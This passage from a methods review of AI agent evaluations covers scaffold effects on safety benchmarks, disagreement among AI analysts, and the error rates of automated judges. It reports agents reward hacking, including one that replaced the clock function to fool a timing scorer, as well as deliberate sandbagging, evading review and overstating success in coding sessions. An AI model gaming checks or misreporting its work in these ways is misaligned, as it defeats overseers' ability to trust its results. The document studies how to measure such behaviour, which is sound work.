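These benchmarks mostly measure success at tasks. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied whether scaffolds also change safety scores, using 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a sycophancy benchmark tests whether it agrees with whatever opinion the user has expressed. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check that a model refuses dangerous requests but not harmless ones that sound dangerous.

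Six models answered every question in four configurations:

- **Direct:** one call to the model.
- **ReAct:** a loop in which the model can reason and use three simple tools.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a last call combines the answers.

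This produced 6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808 records. Gringras analysed 60,112 of them and excluded the other 2,696, mostly because a provider had served Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro on the sycophancy test.

Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when called directly, 75.1% with ReAct, and 75.0% with the critic. Map-reduce lowered the share to 68.6%, which is 7.3 points below direct calls (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the share of independent answers by only +0.4 points across the five models with valid data, but the effect differed widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

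Several of Gringras's preregistered predictions failed. The critic reduced sycophancy by 2.1 points, as predicted, but it did not significantly increase refusals of harmless requests (32.0% against 30.9%). ReAct did not make models more willing to answer "unknown" to ambiguous questions about bias, although the critic did. Gringras predicted that scaffolds would not affect TruthfulQA scores, but map-reduce lowered them from 83.5% to 64.2%. Gringras also expected safety to change steadily as scaffolds became more complex. A test for a trend was significant, but safety stayed almost level across three configurations and then dropped with map-reduce.

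### From a scaffold effect to a format effect

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. Gringras recorded the inputs to the map-reduce calls and found answer options in 75 of 150 inputs to the step that splits the question, but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the workers. Most workers were answering part of a question without seeing the choices, which suggested that the multiple-choice format might explain the drop. In a follow-up experiment, five models received 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

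| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Most of the scores moved by 5 to 20 points between the multiple-choice and open-ended formats, but the scoring method changed too. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the shift cannot be attributed to format alone. The control questions on facts about AI cannot rule out that the judge was lenient, because there are only ten of them and the interval runs from −16 to +15 points.

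Changing the question format reversed the ranking of two models. In multiple-choice form, GPT-5.2 was less sycophantic than Opus, with 57.1% independent answers against 42.1%. In open-ended form, it was more sycophantic, with 60.0% against 75.0%. Each score is based on 70 questions asked in two set-ups. If we treat only the questions as independent and ignore that both models answered the same ones, each 15-point gap has a standard error of about 8 points, so neither ranking is certain. The 30-point swing between formats has a standard error of about 11 or 12 points and is harder to attribute to chance.

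Gringras also tested a version of map-reduce on BBQ and TruthfulQA that gave every worker the options and an instruction to consider them. This recovered 91% of the lost safety for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Across the five models, direct calls gave 854 safe answers out of 1,000, ordinary map-reduce gave 681 and the version with options gave 784, a recovery of about 60% of the loss.

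Missing answer options explain much of the drop, even though models scored higher on BBQ and TruthfulQA when the questions were open-ended. Map-reduce lowered their scores on both benchmarks, probably because workers answer fragments without knowing the choices and the last call has to match their answers to one of the options. When every call received the full question, splitting the work among several calls made almost no difference. The number of correct or safe multiple-choice answers was 772 of 1,100 either way, and the open-ended totals were 837 and 843.

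### The same answers under different analyses

The study also includes several changes to the analysis alone. An earlier version used keywords to detect refusals, although the registered plan specified a judge model. When Gringras replaced the keywords with the judge, four of five exploratory findings turned out to be spurious, reversed or exaggerated. The measured share of intermediate calls that leaked information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. A 14.2-point drop that Gringras calls DeepSeek's "boundary softening" became a rise of 3.6 points.

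Small details of answer extraction mattered just as much. Llama 4 often reasons at length and mentions several options before choosing one. Taking its last answer instead of an earlier one raised its measured accuracy on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side test of commercial agent software, the scoring program counted the pronoun "I" as answer option I. Fixing this bug reduced the gap between two products from 48 points to 15. The specification curve did not reveal the bug. Gringras found it by reading the raw answers, which supports the case for reading trajectories.

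An evaluator can count unreadable answers, like timeouts, as unsafe or exclude them. If they count as unsafe, map-reduce lowers Opus's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks by 14.7 points and GPT-5.2's by 11.5. If they are excluded, the losses are 10.7 and 11.7 points, so GPT-5.2 loses more. Neither gap between the two models is clearly larger than sampling error, but the choice determines which model would look more fragile in a published table.

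### Thirteen contrasts that became significant

Gringras summarised such choices in two specification curves. The main one combines three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two rules for unreadable answers into 18 specifications. Each specification compares three scaffolds with direct calls, giving 54 contrasts. Each contrast yields an odds ratio, which is the odds of a safe answer with the scaffold divided by the odds without it. For the map-reduce scaffold, the odds ratio ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 and was significant in all 18 specifications.

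A wider, exploratory curve varies nine choices across 384 specifications, 256 of which include map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered safety in 249 of those 256, and 233 of the declines were significant. The multi-agent scaffold's effect was less consistent. It slightly lowered safety in the main analysis, but 74.2% of specifications in the exploratory curve showed a significant improvement.

The registered plan called for 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and 500 shuffles of the data. Gringras published fewer specifications and notes that counting the significant specifications in the main curve is not a joint test. Most of the choices in the main curve also change the question being asked. For instance, dropping the sycophancy benchmark changes the definition of average safety. Only changing the rule for unreadable answers leaves the models and benchmarks the same.

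The latest version of the paper, from October 2026, corrects the error calculation in the main curve. The original calculation treated all answers as independent, while the new one groups answers to the same question. The odds ratios did not change, but 13 of the 54 contrasts became significant and none lost significance. All 13 involve ReAct or the multi-agent scaffold, which together went from 14 to 27 significant contrasts out of 36.

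Grouping related observations usually widens an interval, as in Miller's reading-test example, but here it narrowed the intervals because each question appears both with and without the scaffold, as in a paired comparison. ReAct's average effect of −0.8 points has an interval from −1.7 to +0.2 if the answers are treated as independent. When Gringras resampled whole questions, the interval was −1.2 to −0.2.

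Eleven of the new significant results indicate that a scaffold reduced safety, and two indicate that ReAct improved it. ReAct's effect can be significant in either direction, probably because ReAct lowered the score on the refusal benchmark by 5.2 points and barely changed the other three, so its average effect depends on which benchmarks remain in the analysis. The correction changed whether many results were significant, but not how large the effects were. The average effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are still within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered as too small to matter.

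### What changed since February

The October paper is also more cautious than Gringras's February post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*.

| Result | February post | October paper |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of map-reduce | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |
| BBQ, open-ended minus multiple choice | +16.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Reliability of a combined safety score (G) | 0.000 | 0.251 |
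| Explanation of the map-reduce effect | "actually a format finding" | missing options explain part of it |
| Status of the format experiment | confirmatory | exploratory, with a design fixed before data collection |

The BBQ correction changed only the multiple-choice score, which rose from 83.0% to 94.3%. The open-ended score stayed at 99.2%, so the gap between the two formats shrank from 16.2 to 4.9 percentage points. Without the correction, a reader of *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* would have thought the effect of format on measured bias was more than three times as large.

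G estimates how far differences between models' average scores would persist with other scaffolds and benchmarks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Its 95% interval in the October paper is wide, from 0.000 to 0.879, largely because only five models had complete data. A combined safety score could therefore be meaningless or fairly reliable, although the earlier February post treated a G of zero as proof that it is meaningless.

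Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in individual answers, while the choice of scaffold explains 0.5%. Gringras presents this as evidence that measurement matters more than scaffolding, but the benchmarks' averages would differ even if every measurement were perfect, because the benchmarks test different behaviours and some are much harder than others.

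The study's main limitation for agent evaluations is that it has few real trajectories. The questions are short, and most have a single correct option. Models used a tool in only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct records with data on tool use, and no model worked for hours in an environment it could damage. The lost answer options have a plausible counterpart in longer tasks, where an agent that delegates work may fail to pass on a warning.

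The design also cannot separate scaffold effects from run noise on individual questions, because each model answered each question once per configuration. The scaffolded and direct answers received different labels in 14.8% of paired comparisons. Gringras would have needed to repeat the direct calls to know how many of these differences the scaffolds caused.

### When AI agents do the analysis

People chose the analysis in most of these studies, but evaluators could soon leave that choice to AI agents. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) measured how much agents' analyses differ. They gave the agents a data set, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and let them choose everything else, from how to clean the data to how to calculate the errors.

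The study used three data sets: the red-card data, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American survey data on television news and political views. Four models worked under five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and one described it as plausible. The fourth told the agent to search exhaustively for the strongest support it could defend. The fifth and most extreme added that the agent must maximise the evidence by any means and not mention this in its report. A separate auditor model read each full transcript, and 3,303 of 4,946 analyses passed its check.

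Even the analyses that passed often contradicted each other. In the survey data, some estimated a positive effect and others a negative one. Depending on the data set, the share supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most extreme instructions than under the sceptical ones. Results also depended on the choice of model, especially for the red-card and programming data. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference, so the large shifts came mainly from telling agents to search for a result.

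The auditor rejected 57% of analyses under the most extreme instructions, compared with 23% under neutral ones. These rejections reduced the bias but did not remove it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts, so it may have missed weaknesses it shared with them.

Bertran and colleagues also reduced the disagreement by giving agents the published method of one human team from the red-card project and letting them depart from it. The new estimates clustered around the team's original result, which suggests that the details the team did not state mattered little.

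Later studies disagree about how much particular choices explain such differences. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents analysed the same stock-market data, and a single choice explained up to 95% of the variation in estimates for a hypothesis. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), however, 15 recorded decisions explained only 16% of the variation in estimates for OpenAI's Codex, 4% for human teams and 0.2% for Claude Code. These records may be incomplete. In *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng note that about a third of the choices recovered from the analyses by Bertran and colleagues did not fit the categories used to classify them.

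Using many agents does not guarantee a wide range of methods either. In the stock-market study, 87% of agents based on Claude Sonnet measured market efficiency with one family of statistics, and every agent based on Claude Opus used another. An evaluator who ran a hundred copies of Opus could mistake their close agreement on that choice for robustness.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) proposes the m-value, which measures how extreme a published result is compared with the results of plausible analyses produced by AI agents. In a project where 42 human teams studied immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. A low m-value is a reason to examine an analysis but doesn't prove bias, because the best method may be one that few agents choose.

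None of these studies used agent trajectories. Their data were mostly tables of numbers, whereas a trajectory has to be read and labelled before anyone can calculate a rate. This step could make analyses of trajectories differ more, although a clear definition of failure could make them differ less. The risk of selective reporting applies more directly. A developer could ask a hundred agents whether its new model is safer, publish the most favourable answer and describe a method that looks reasonable.

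### Shifts and noise in the same units

These results are all in percentage points and can be compared directly with noise in a failure rate, except for the figures from Bertran and colleagues, which are shares of analysts who reached a given conclusion.

| Change | What changed | Shift in points | Standard error of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different harness, GPT-5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | set-up | 15.7 | at most 3.3 |
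| Different prompts, SQuAD2.0 | set-up | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Map-reduce instead of direct calls | set-up | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| ReAct instead of direct calls | set-up | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Different answer extraction, Llama 4 on BBQ | analysis | 16.3 | no run noise |
| Unreadable answers excluded, Opus's map-reduce loss | analysis | 4.0 | no run noise |
| Unreadable answers excluded, GPT-5.2's map-reduce loss | analysis | 0.2 | no run noise |

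When two analyses use the same answers, the difference between their results contains no run-to-run noise, although it could be larger or smaller on new answers. Two single passes of one agent through SWE-Bench-Verified typically differ by about 2.1 points, so a 4-point shift from changing the analysis would be roughly twice as large. Averaging nine passes per agent reduces the noise to 0.7 points but would not reduce the shift.

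Analysis and set-up can easily affect results more than run noise does, but not always. The table includes striking examples that researchers had reason to report, and its smallest shifts are well below the noise between two passes. The largest shifts came from changing what the model could see, how the scaffold worked or how a program read the answer. An evaluator should check those before minor variations in the statistics.

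A shift in scores matters less for a comparison if it affects both agents equally. In the sycophancy test, open-ended questions raised Opus's score by 32.9 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.9. If both had risen by 18 points, the gap between them would have stayed the same. Studies of analytic choices should therefore report how each choice changes the gap between agents as well as their individual scores.

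### Many teams and one set of trajectories

The most direct test would be to give many teams the same trajectories and ask each which agent is safer, but nobody appears to have done this. The 2025 joint exercise came close, with institutes from Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU analysing transcripts of the hacking tasks. But UK AISI explains that they divided the work among themselves, so their results cannot show how much teams differ.

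One possible design would use two agents that each attempt the same 100 tasks ten times, for 2,000 trajectories in all. Thirty independent teams would receive the logs and the same question, and each would submit its labels, its estimate and a procedure that others could run. The organisers would then apply every team's procedure separately to each of the ten passes. If D_ij is the difference between the agents that team i's procedure finds in pass j, then

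D_ij = μ + t_i + r_j + e_ij

where μ is the average difference, t_i is the effect of the team's choices, r_j is the luck of the pass, and e_ij is what remains. A result that one team obtains from K passes has variance

σ_t² + (σ_r² + σ_e²)/K

so more runs reduce only the second part. Suppose the noise in one pass is 2.1 points. If teams' choices have a standard deviation of 3 points, going from one pass to ten reduces the total error only from 3.7 points to 3.1. If the choices have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the same extra runs reduce it from 2.2 to 0.8. Thirty teams would be enough to estimate the teams' standard deviation to within about 13%, in the sense of one standard error.

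The teams should do the analysis twice. In the first round, they would receive only a general question, such as which agent is less likely to destroy data. In the second, the organisers would specify what counts as destruction and how to treat timeouts. Any drop in disagreement between rounds would show how much of the disagreement came from teams answering different questions. The organisers could add AI analysts cheaply, provided they used several models. If each team had a judge read each trajectory once, each round would need 60,000 readings and no agent runs beyond the original 2,000.

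## Whether automated judges can count failures correctly

The proposed study with thirty teams would have a judge read all 2,000 trajectories, and many large agent evaluations already use language models to label trajectories. More runs and better statistical models do not correct errors in those labels. An evaluator with an imperfect judge can still calculate a failure rate, but only after measuring how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

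### How many flags are real

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless runs it leaves unflagged. Its *precision* is the share of its flags that are real failures. Precision depends on how common failures are, so the same judge can be precise in one study and imprecise in another.

Suppose an agent fails in 1% of 10,000 runs, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 198 (2%) of the 9,900 harmless runs. It flags 288 runs in total, or about 2.9%, and only 31% of those are actual failures.

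| True failure rate | Share of runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.6% | 92% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 70% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |

At a true failure rate of 20%, missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel, so the flagged share is almost right. At a true rate of 0.1%, the flagged share is 2.1%, about 20 times the true rate, and making the agent perfectly safe would lower it only to 2.0%.

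### Working back to the true rate

If the evaluator knows the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp, they can calculate the true rate p from the flagged share q. Flags come from real failures that the judge catches and harmless runs that it mislabels, so

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in p gives q = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + 1 − Sp, and therefore

p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

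In the example, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088/0.88, or 1%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct surveys based on imperfect medical tests.

The evaluator has to estimate the specificity, which makes the corrected failure rate uncertain. Suppose they hand-check 200 harmless runs and the judge flags four, giving an estimated specificity of 98%. By chance, the judge might instead have flagged two, which would give a corrected failure rate of 2.1%, or six, which would give a rate just below zero.

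The standard error of the specificity is √(0.98 × 0.02/200), or 1.0 percentage point. This produces an error of about 1.1 points in the corrected rate, which is larger than the 1% the evaluator wants to measure. Judging more runs would hardly help, because the sampling error from the 10,000 judged runs is only 0.2 points. To reduce the error from the specificity to 0.2 points, a person would have to check about 6,200 harmless runs.

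If the judge has the same error rates on two agents' runs, its errors shrink the measured difference between the agents and add noise. Distinguishing failure rates of 1% and 2% with 80% power takes about 2,300 independent runs per agent with perfect labels, and about 6,500 with this judge.

An automated judge can make two equally safe agents look different if it wrongly flags one more often than the other. Suppose both agents fail in 1% of runs, but one explains its commands in more alarming language, so the judge wrongly flags 4% of its harmless runs, compared with 2% of the other agent's. With 1,000 runs per agent, an ordinary significance test would show that agent to be less safe about 63% of the time. With 10,000 runs each, this would happen almost every time, because more runs reduce random error but not the judge's bias.

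### How well judges detect cheating and sabotage

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) reports error rates for judges that read agent trajectories. It contains 10,919 trajectories from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, of which 1,014 were benign and 1,676 showed an unwanted behaviour. METR focused on reward hacking, where the agent exploits the scoring or breaks the task's rules, and sandbagging, where it deliberately underperforms.

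The judges scored each trajectory from 0 to 10. Such scores are commonly summarized by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. The best judges reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. The evaluator has to set a threshold to turn scores into flags. METR estimated that its staff could handle false flags on about 5% of benign runs, and with the threshold set to give that rate, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

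These are good results for finding runs to review. But if an agent cheated in 1% of runs, a judge with 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 5.8% of all runs, and about one in seven of those flags would be correct. The sensitivity is also uncertain. The dataset has 103 natural examples of reward hacking, and if the 87% is based on those, its 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 92%.

The figure for sandbagging may be too optimistic. Natural examples were scarce and none was severe, so METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model remove references to the instruction from its reasoning. The resulting examples are often obvious. Judges also did noticeably worse on sandbagging when they could not see the agent's reasoning, which suggests they would miss an agent that did not reveal its intention there.

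Automated judges can also miss obvious cases. In one run, an agent that had to speed up a program replaced the clock function so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this run a score of 0 and described the agent's work as valid optimisation.

Errors in the reference labels limit how accurately a judge can be tested. The other 8,229 trajectories in MALT are presumed benign, but METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If those errors are all unnoticed failures, a perfect judge would flag about 6% of the "benign" runs and appear to have a specificity of about 94%. METR avoided this problem by testing judges only on the reviewed trajectories.

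### A 2% rate in real coding sessions

The research group Transluce used an automated judge to count rare behaviour in ordinary use of coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) reports that agents severely weakened or evaded review of their work in 1.9% of sessions in a public collection, and severely overstated their success in 1.8%. The whole study covered 8,600 sessions, including some of Transluce's own.

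Even a judge with 99% specificity would wrongly flag 1% of harmless sessions, so at rates this low, about half of the 1.9% flagged would be false positives. To reduce this risk, Transluce revised the rubric after spot-checking severe flags from 100 random sessions, then had a second model argue against each severe flag before deciding whether to keep it.

Checking the flagged sessions again can raise precision but cannot find cases the judge missed. A random sample of 100 sessions would contain about two severe cases of each kind, far too few to estimate sensitivity. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also reports that omissions, such as never starting a required review, were hard to detect because the judge had to check the entire transcript. The true rate could therefore be above or below 2%.

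The rate may also differ for other users. One person's sessions supplied almost half of the severe cases of evading review, perhaps because that person had written explicit review rules that the agents could break. Those cases are not independent, so the sampling error is larger than it would be for the same number of independent sessions.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Evaluators often report how frequently a judge agrees with human labels. When failures are rare, agreement can be higher for a judge that misses every failure than for one that finds most of them. If 1% of runs are failures, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people on 99% of runs, while a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity agrees on only 97.9%.

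Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were independent but kept their overall frequencies. The judge that never flags anything has a κ of 0, and the useful judge has a κ of 0.46.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judge models on three public benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers, raw agreement exceeded κ by 34 to 41 percentage points. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, which κ corrects for. But at the chance rate they give, about one third, 85% agreement would produce a κ of 0.78, not the reported κ of about 0.48. They excluded ties from raw agreement but probably included them in κ, which would explain much of the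 gap.

Their other results are more useful to people who evaluate agents. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest κ on MT-Bench but only the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify the objectively correct answer. So a judge's success on one kind of data is weak evidence that it will work on another. None of the three benchmarks consists of agent trajectories, so these rankings may not apply to them.

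Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can be both consistent and biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so it almost always repeated its verdicts. Yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas a fair judge would have chosen each position equally often. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that neither reliability nor validity limits the other. It also reports that judging methods blind to the property being judged reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, so moderate agreement may not show that a judge is measuring the right thing.

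### Five readings of one run

Pilditch and colleagues developed Transect at the UK AI Security Institute to help people follow long trajectories, using judges to label what the agent was doing at each point. In their October 2026 case study, they had Claude Opus 4.7 read each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times and label its research activity each time. All five labels agreed for 474 outputs (81.7%). Pilditch and colleagues warn that this agreement measures only the judge's stability, and that checking whether the labels are correct requires an outside reference such as independent expert labels.

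The agent in that run was also Claude Opus 4.7, so the judge may share some of the agent's blind spots. Repeated readings cannot reveal this. If five readings made independent mistakes and each had 98% specificity, a majority vote would wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 13,000. But if the same feature of a run misleads the judge in every reading, the vote still flags 2% of harmless runs. Transect's reports therefore display a warning when a judge's average agreement with itself is above 95%, as well as below 80%.

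A judge can also label outputs consistently and still miss some of what they contain. The judge labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. Pilditch and colleagues point out that the agent may have rarely formed hypotheses, or the judge may have overlooked them because each output could have only one main label. The 2,900 readings behind these labels all concern one attempt at one task, so they don't show how much attempts vary.

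Anyone using Transect to study failures should also check which attempts it analyses. By default, it selects the earliest successful attempt at a task, or the earliest attempt if none succeeded. Suppose an agent passes 40% of attempts and destroys data in 5% of its successful attempts and 30% of its failed ones, or 20% overall. If it made five attempts at every task, with the same chances on each, the rate among the selected attempts would be only about 7%. Pilditch and colleagues tell analysts who need all attempts, or a pre-specified sample, to set the selection themselves.

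### A judge with almost perfect scores

The refusal judge in the seven-step procedure of Dubois and colleagues appears to have almost no errors. On 400 hand-labelled trajectories, it scored 99.0% for accuracy across its four categories. For the simpler question of whether the agent refused at all, it had an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one number:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

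where TP is the number of real failures (here, refusals) that the judge flags, FP the number of false flags and FN the number of failures it misses. On 400 trajectories, 0.998 corresponds to a single mistake. It also implies that at least 200 of the trajectories were refusals, if that is the category the formula counts as positive.

A judge with a high F1 on such a balanced set can have a much lower F1 when the behaviour is rare. The judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would have a precision of 98% if half the runs were failures, but only 31% if 1% were. Dubois and colleagues recommend including extra examples of rare categories in the validation set, because sensitivity is otherwise hard to measure. The evaluator then has to recalculate precision using the failure rate in the full data.

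It is also unclear which judge the score applies to. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the judge but give the result for Claude Sonnet 4, although they advise validating again whenever the model changes. One researcher supplied all the labels because they considered refusal fairly objective.

The team's second test, of the revised rubric on the same 400 trajectories, carries a risk of overfitting, in which a rubric improves on the cases that shaped it without improving on others. Even choosing among several wordings can inflate the score. Suppose an evaluator tries ten rubric wordings, each of which is truly 95% accurate, on 100 labelled runs. If their mistakes are independent, the best wording will make about two errors on average and appear 98% accurate. (Different wordings tend to fail on the same runs, which makes the inflation smaller.)

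In their guidance, Dubois and colleagues warn against overfitting, and they list the right size for a validation set as an open question. The solution is to keep a second labelled set that nobody looks at until the rubric is final. Pilditch and colleagues add that if results from that set lead someone to revise the rubric again, the next test needs new data.

### Correcting many judge labels with a few human ones

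Even a properly validated judge has some bias, so the next step is to include its errors in the statistical analysis. *Prediction-powered inference* does this with a random sample of trajectories that people have also labelled. Let f_i be the judge's label for run i (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise) and y_i the human label. If the judge labels all N runs and people label n of them, the simplest estimate of the failure rate is

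(1/N) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i)

The estimate is the judge's failure rate over all the runs plus the average difference between the human and judge labels (human minus judge) in the sample. Suppose the judge flags 25% of 10,000 runs, and in a sample of 200 it flags 50 where people find 40 failures. The judge overcounts by 10 in 200, or 5 percentage points, so the estimate is 25% − 5% = 20%. The evaluator does not need to know why the judge is wrong, and the confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the correction.

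In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) applied this method to nine common statistical tests, using a version that gives the judge's labels less weight when they track the human labels poorly. Arawjo ran each test on 2,046 simulated situations with no real difference, and the false positive rate stayed near the intended 5%. The same tests often produced far more false positives on uncorrected judge labels.

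High agreement between judge and human labels did not prevent false positives. In one simulated setting with yes-or-no labels, they occurred about 37% of the time even with a κ of 0.81. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias is easy to detect when the judge has little random error.

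Arawjo also gives an example with real data: 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained raters found no significant difference in essay quality between the topics (p = 0.47). Six language models also scored the essays. On 30 essays per topic, their average score agreed with the human scores with a weighted κ of 0.66. A test on the models' scores alone showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). After correction with the 120 human scores, the p-value was 0.31.

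The models scored essays about being busy too generously and essays about distance learning slightly too harshly. An evaluator who compares agents with different writing styles could likewise score one agent too generously and another too harshly.

How much the judge's labels help depends on ρ, the correlation between judge and human labels. The effective number of human labels is

n_eff = n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

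Arawjo recommends using a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using one with a ρ² below 0.2. In the simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made a set of human labels as useful as a set about 1.5 times as large. The table shows the formula's results for the judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, using 200 human labels and 10,000 judged runs.

| True failure rate | ρ² | Effective number of human labels |
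|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.79 | 870 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 500 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 270 |

When failures are common, the automated judge improves the estimate of the failure rate as much as hundreds of extra human labels would. At a failure rate of 1%, the improvement is equivalent to only about 70 extra labels, and the standard error is still 0.6 percentage points.

The method requires people to label a random sample of runs rather than the ones that look interesting, and the evaluator must tune the judge on different data. To compare two agents on the same tasks, people should label both agents' runs on each sampled task. The human labels must also be accurate, because the correction moves the estimate towards them. Arawjo's software cannot yet combine the correction with repeated runs, which is a serious limitation for agent evaluations.

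Perfect agreement in a small sample can also mislead. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition. If the judge matches all 30, the method treats it as perfect, but its error rate could be as high as 9.5%, by the same calculation that gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no failures are observed. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial mistakes, one in each direction, to keep the interval from becoming too narrow.

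### Spending human labels on rare failures

Labelling 30 random runs is of little use when a failure occurs in 1% of runs, because there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 contains it. It is better to have people read the flagged runs, which contain most of the failures. Among 10,000 runs with 288 flagged, reading every flagged run would confirm 90 failures, which would show that the failure rate in these runs is at least 0.9%, whatever the judge's specificity.

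The evaluator also needs to check for failures the judge missed. If people read 200 of the 9,712 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and find no failures, up to 1.5% of the unflagged runs could still be failures. The total would then be at most 234 failures, or 2.3% of all runs. Reading 1,000 unflagged runs without finding a failure would reduce this upper limit to 1.2%. Even with the smaller check, 488 readings give a firm lower limit on the failure rate, whereas the formula based on specificity needed thousands of readings to distinguish a 1% rate from zero.

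This plan is realistic for short trajectories. For longer ones, Dubois and colleagues advise having the judge cite the passage behind each label, so that a person can check a flag without reading the whole run. An unflagged run has no such passage, so someone has to read all of it. Few teams can do that for hundreds of runs with millions of tokens each. They can instead estimate the judge's sensitivity by adding runs with planted failures, much as METR did with prompted sandbagging. Planted failures tend to be more obvious than natural ones, so the estimate will probably be too high.

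## Whether the analysis should be fixed before trajectories are read

An evaluator who revises a judge's rubric on one set of labelled runs has to test it on another. Similarly, a hypothesis about agents that came from reading one set of trajectories has to be tested on different ones. Researchers usually guard against testing an idea on the data that suggested it by pre-registering, which means publicly recording their hypotheses and analysis choices before they see the data. Evaluators disagree about how well pre-registration suits agent evaluations, since a plan written in advance covers only the failures that someone thought of.

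### Ideas that come from the data

Suppose an evaluator reads 40 runs of the disk-space task, 8 of them destructive. The agent began by searching for large folders in 6 of the 8 destructive runs and 10 of the 32 harmless ones, and an exact test gives p = 0.04. But the evaluator chose to test this habit because the pattern stood out in these same runs, and would have noticed many others just as readily. If 20 habits were equally visible and none was related to destructive behavior, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would look significant at the 0.05 level, assuming independent tests. The habit may still be related to destructive behavior, but the p-value is not good evidence that it is.

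Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that agent research is unusually prone to this problem because researchers have many defensible choices and can rerun experiments cheaply. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number mentioned earlier. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

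In Vaccaro's registration template, researchers state the exact model versions, full prompts, the judge's prompt and the rule for handling refused or malformed answers. They also report their history of pilot tests, since a researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that gave the expected result.

### Failures nobody listed

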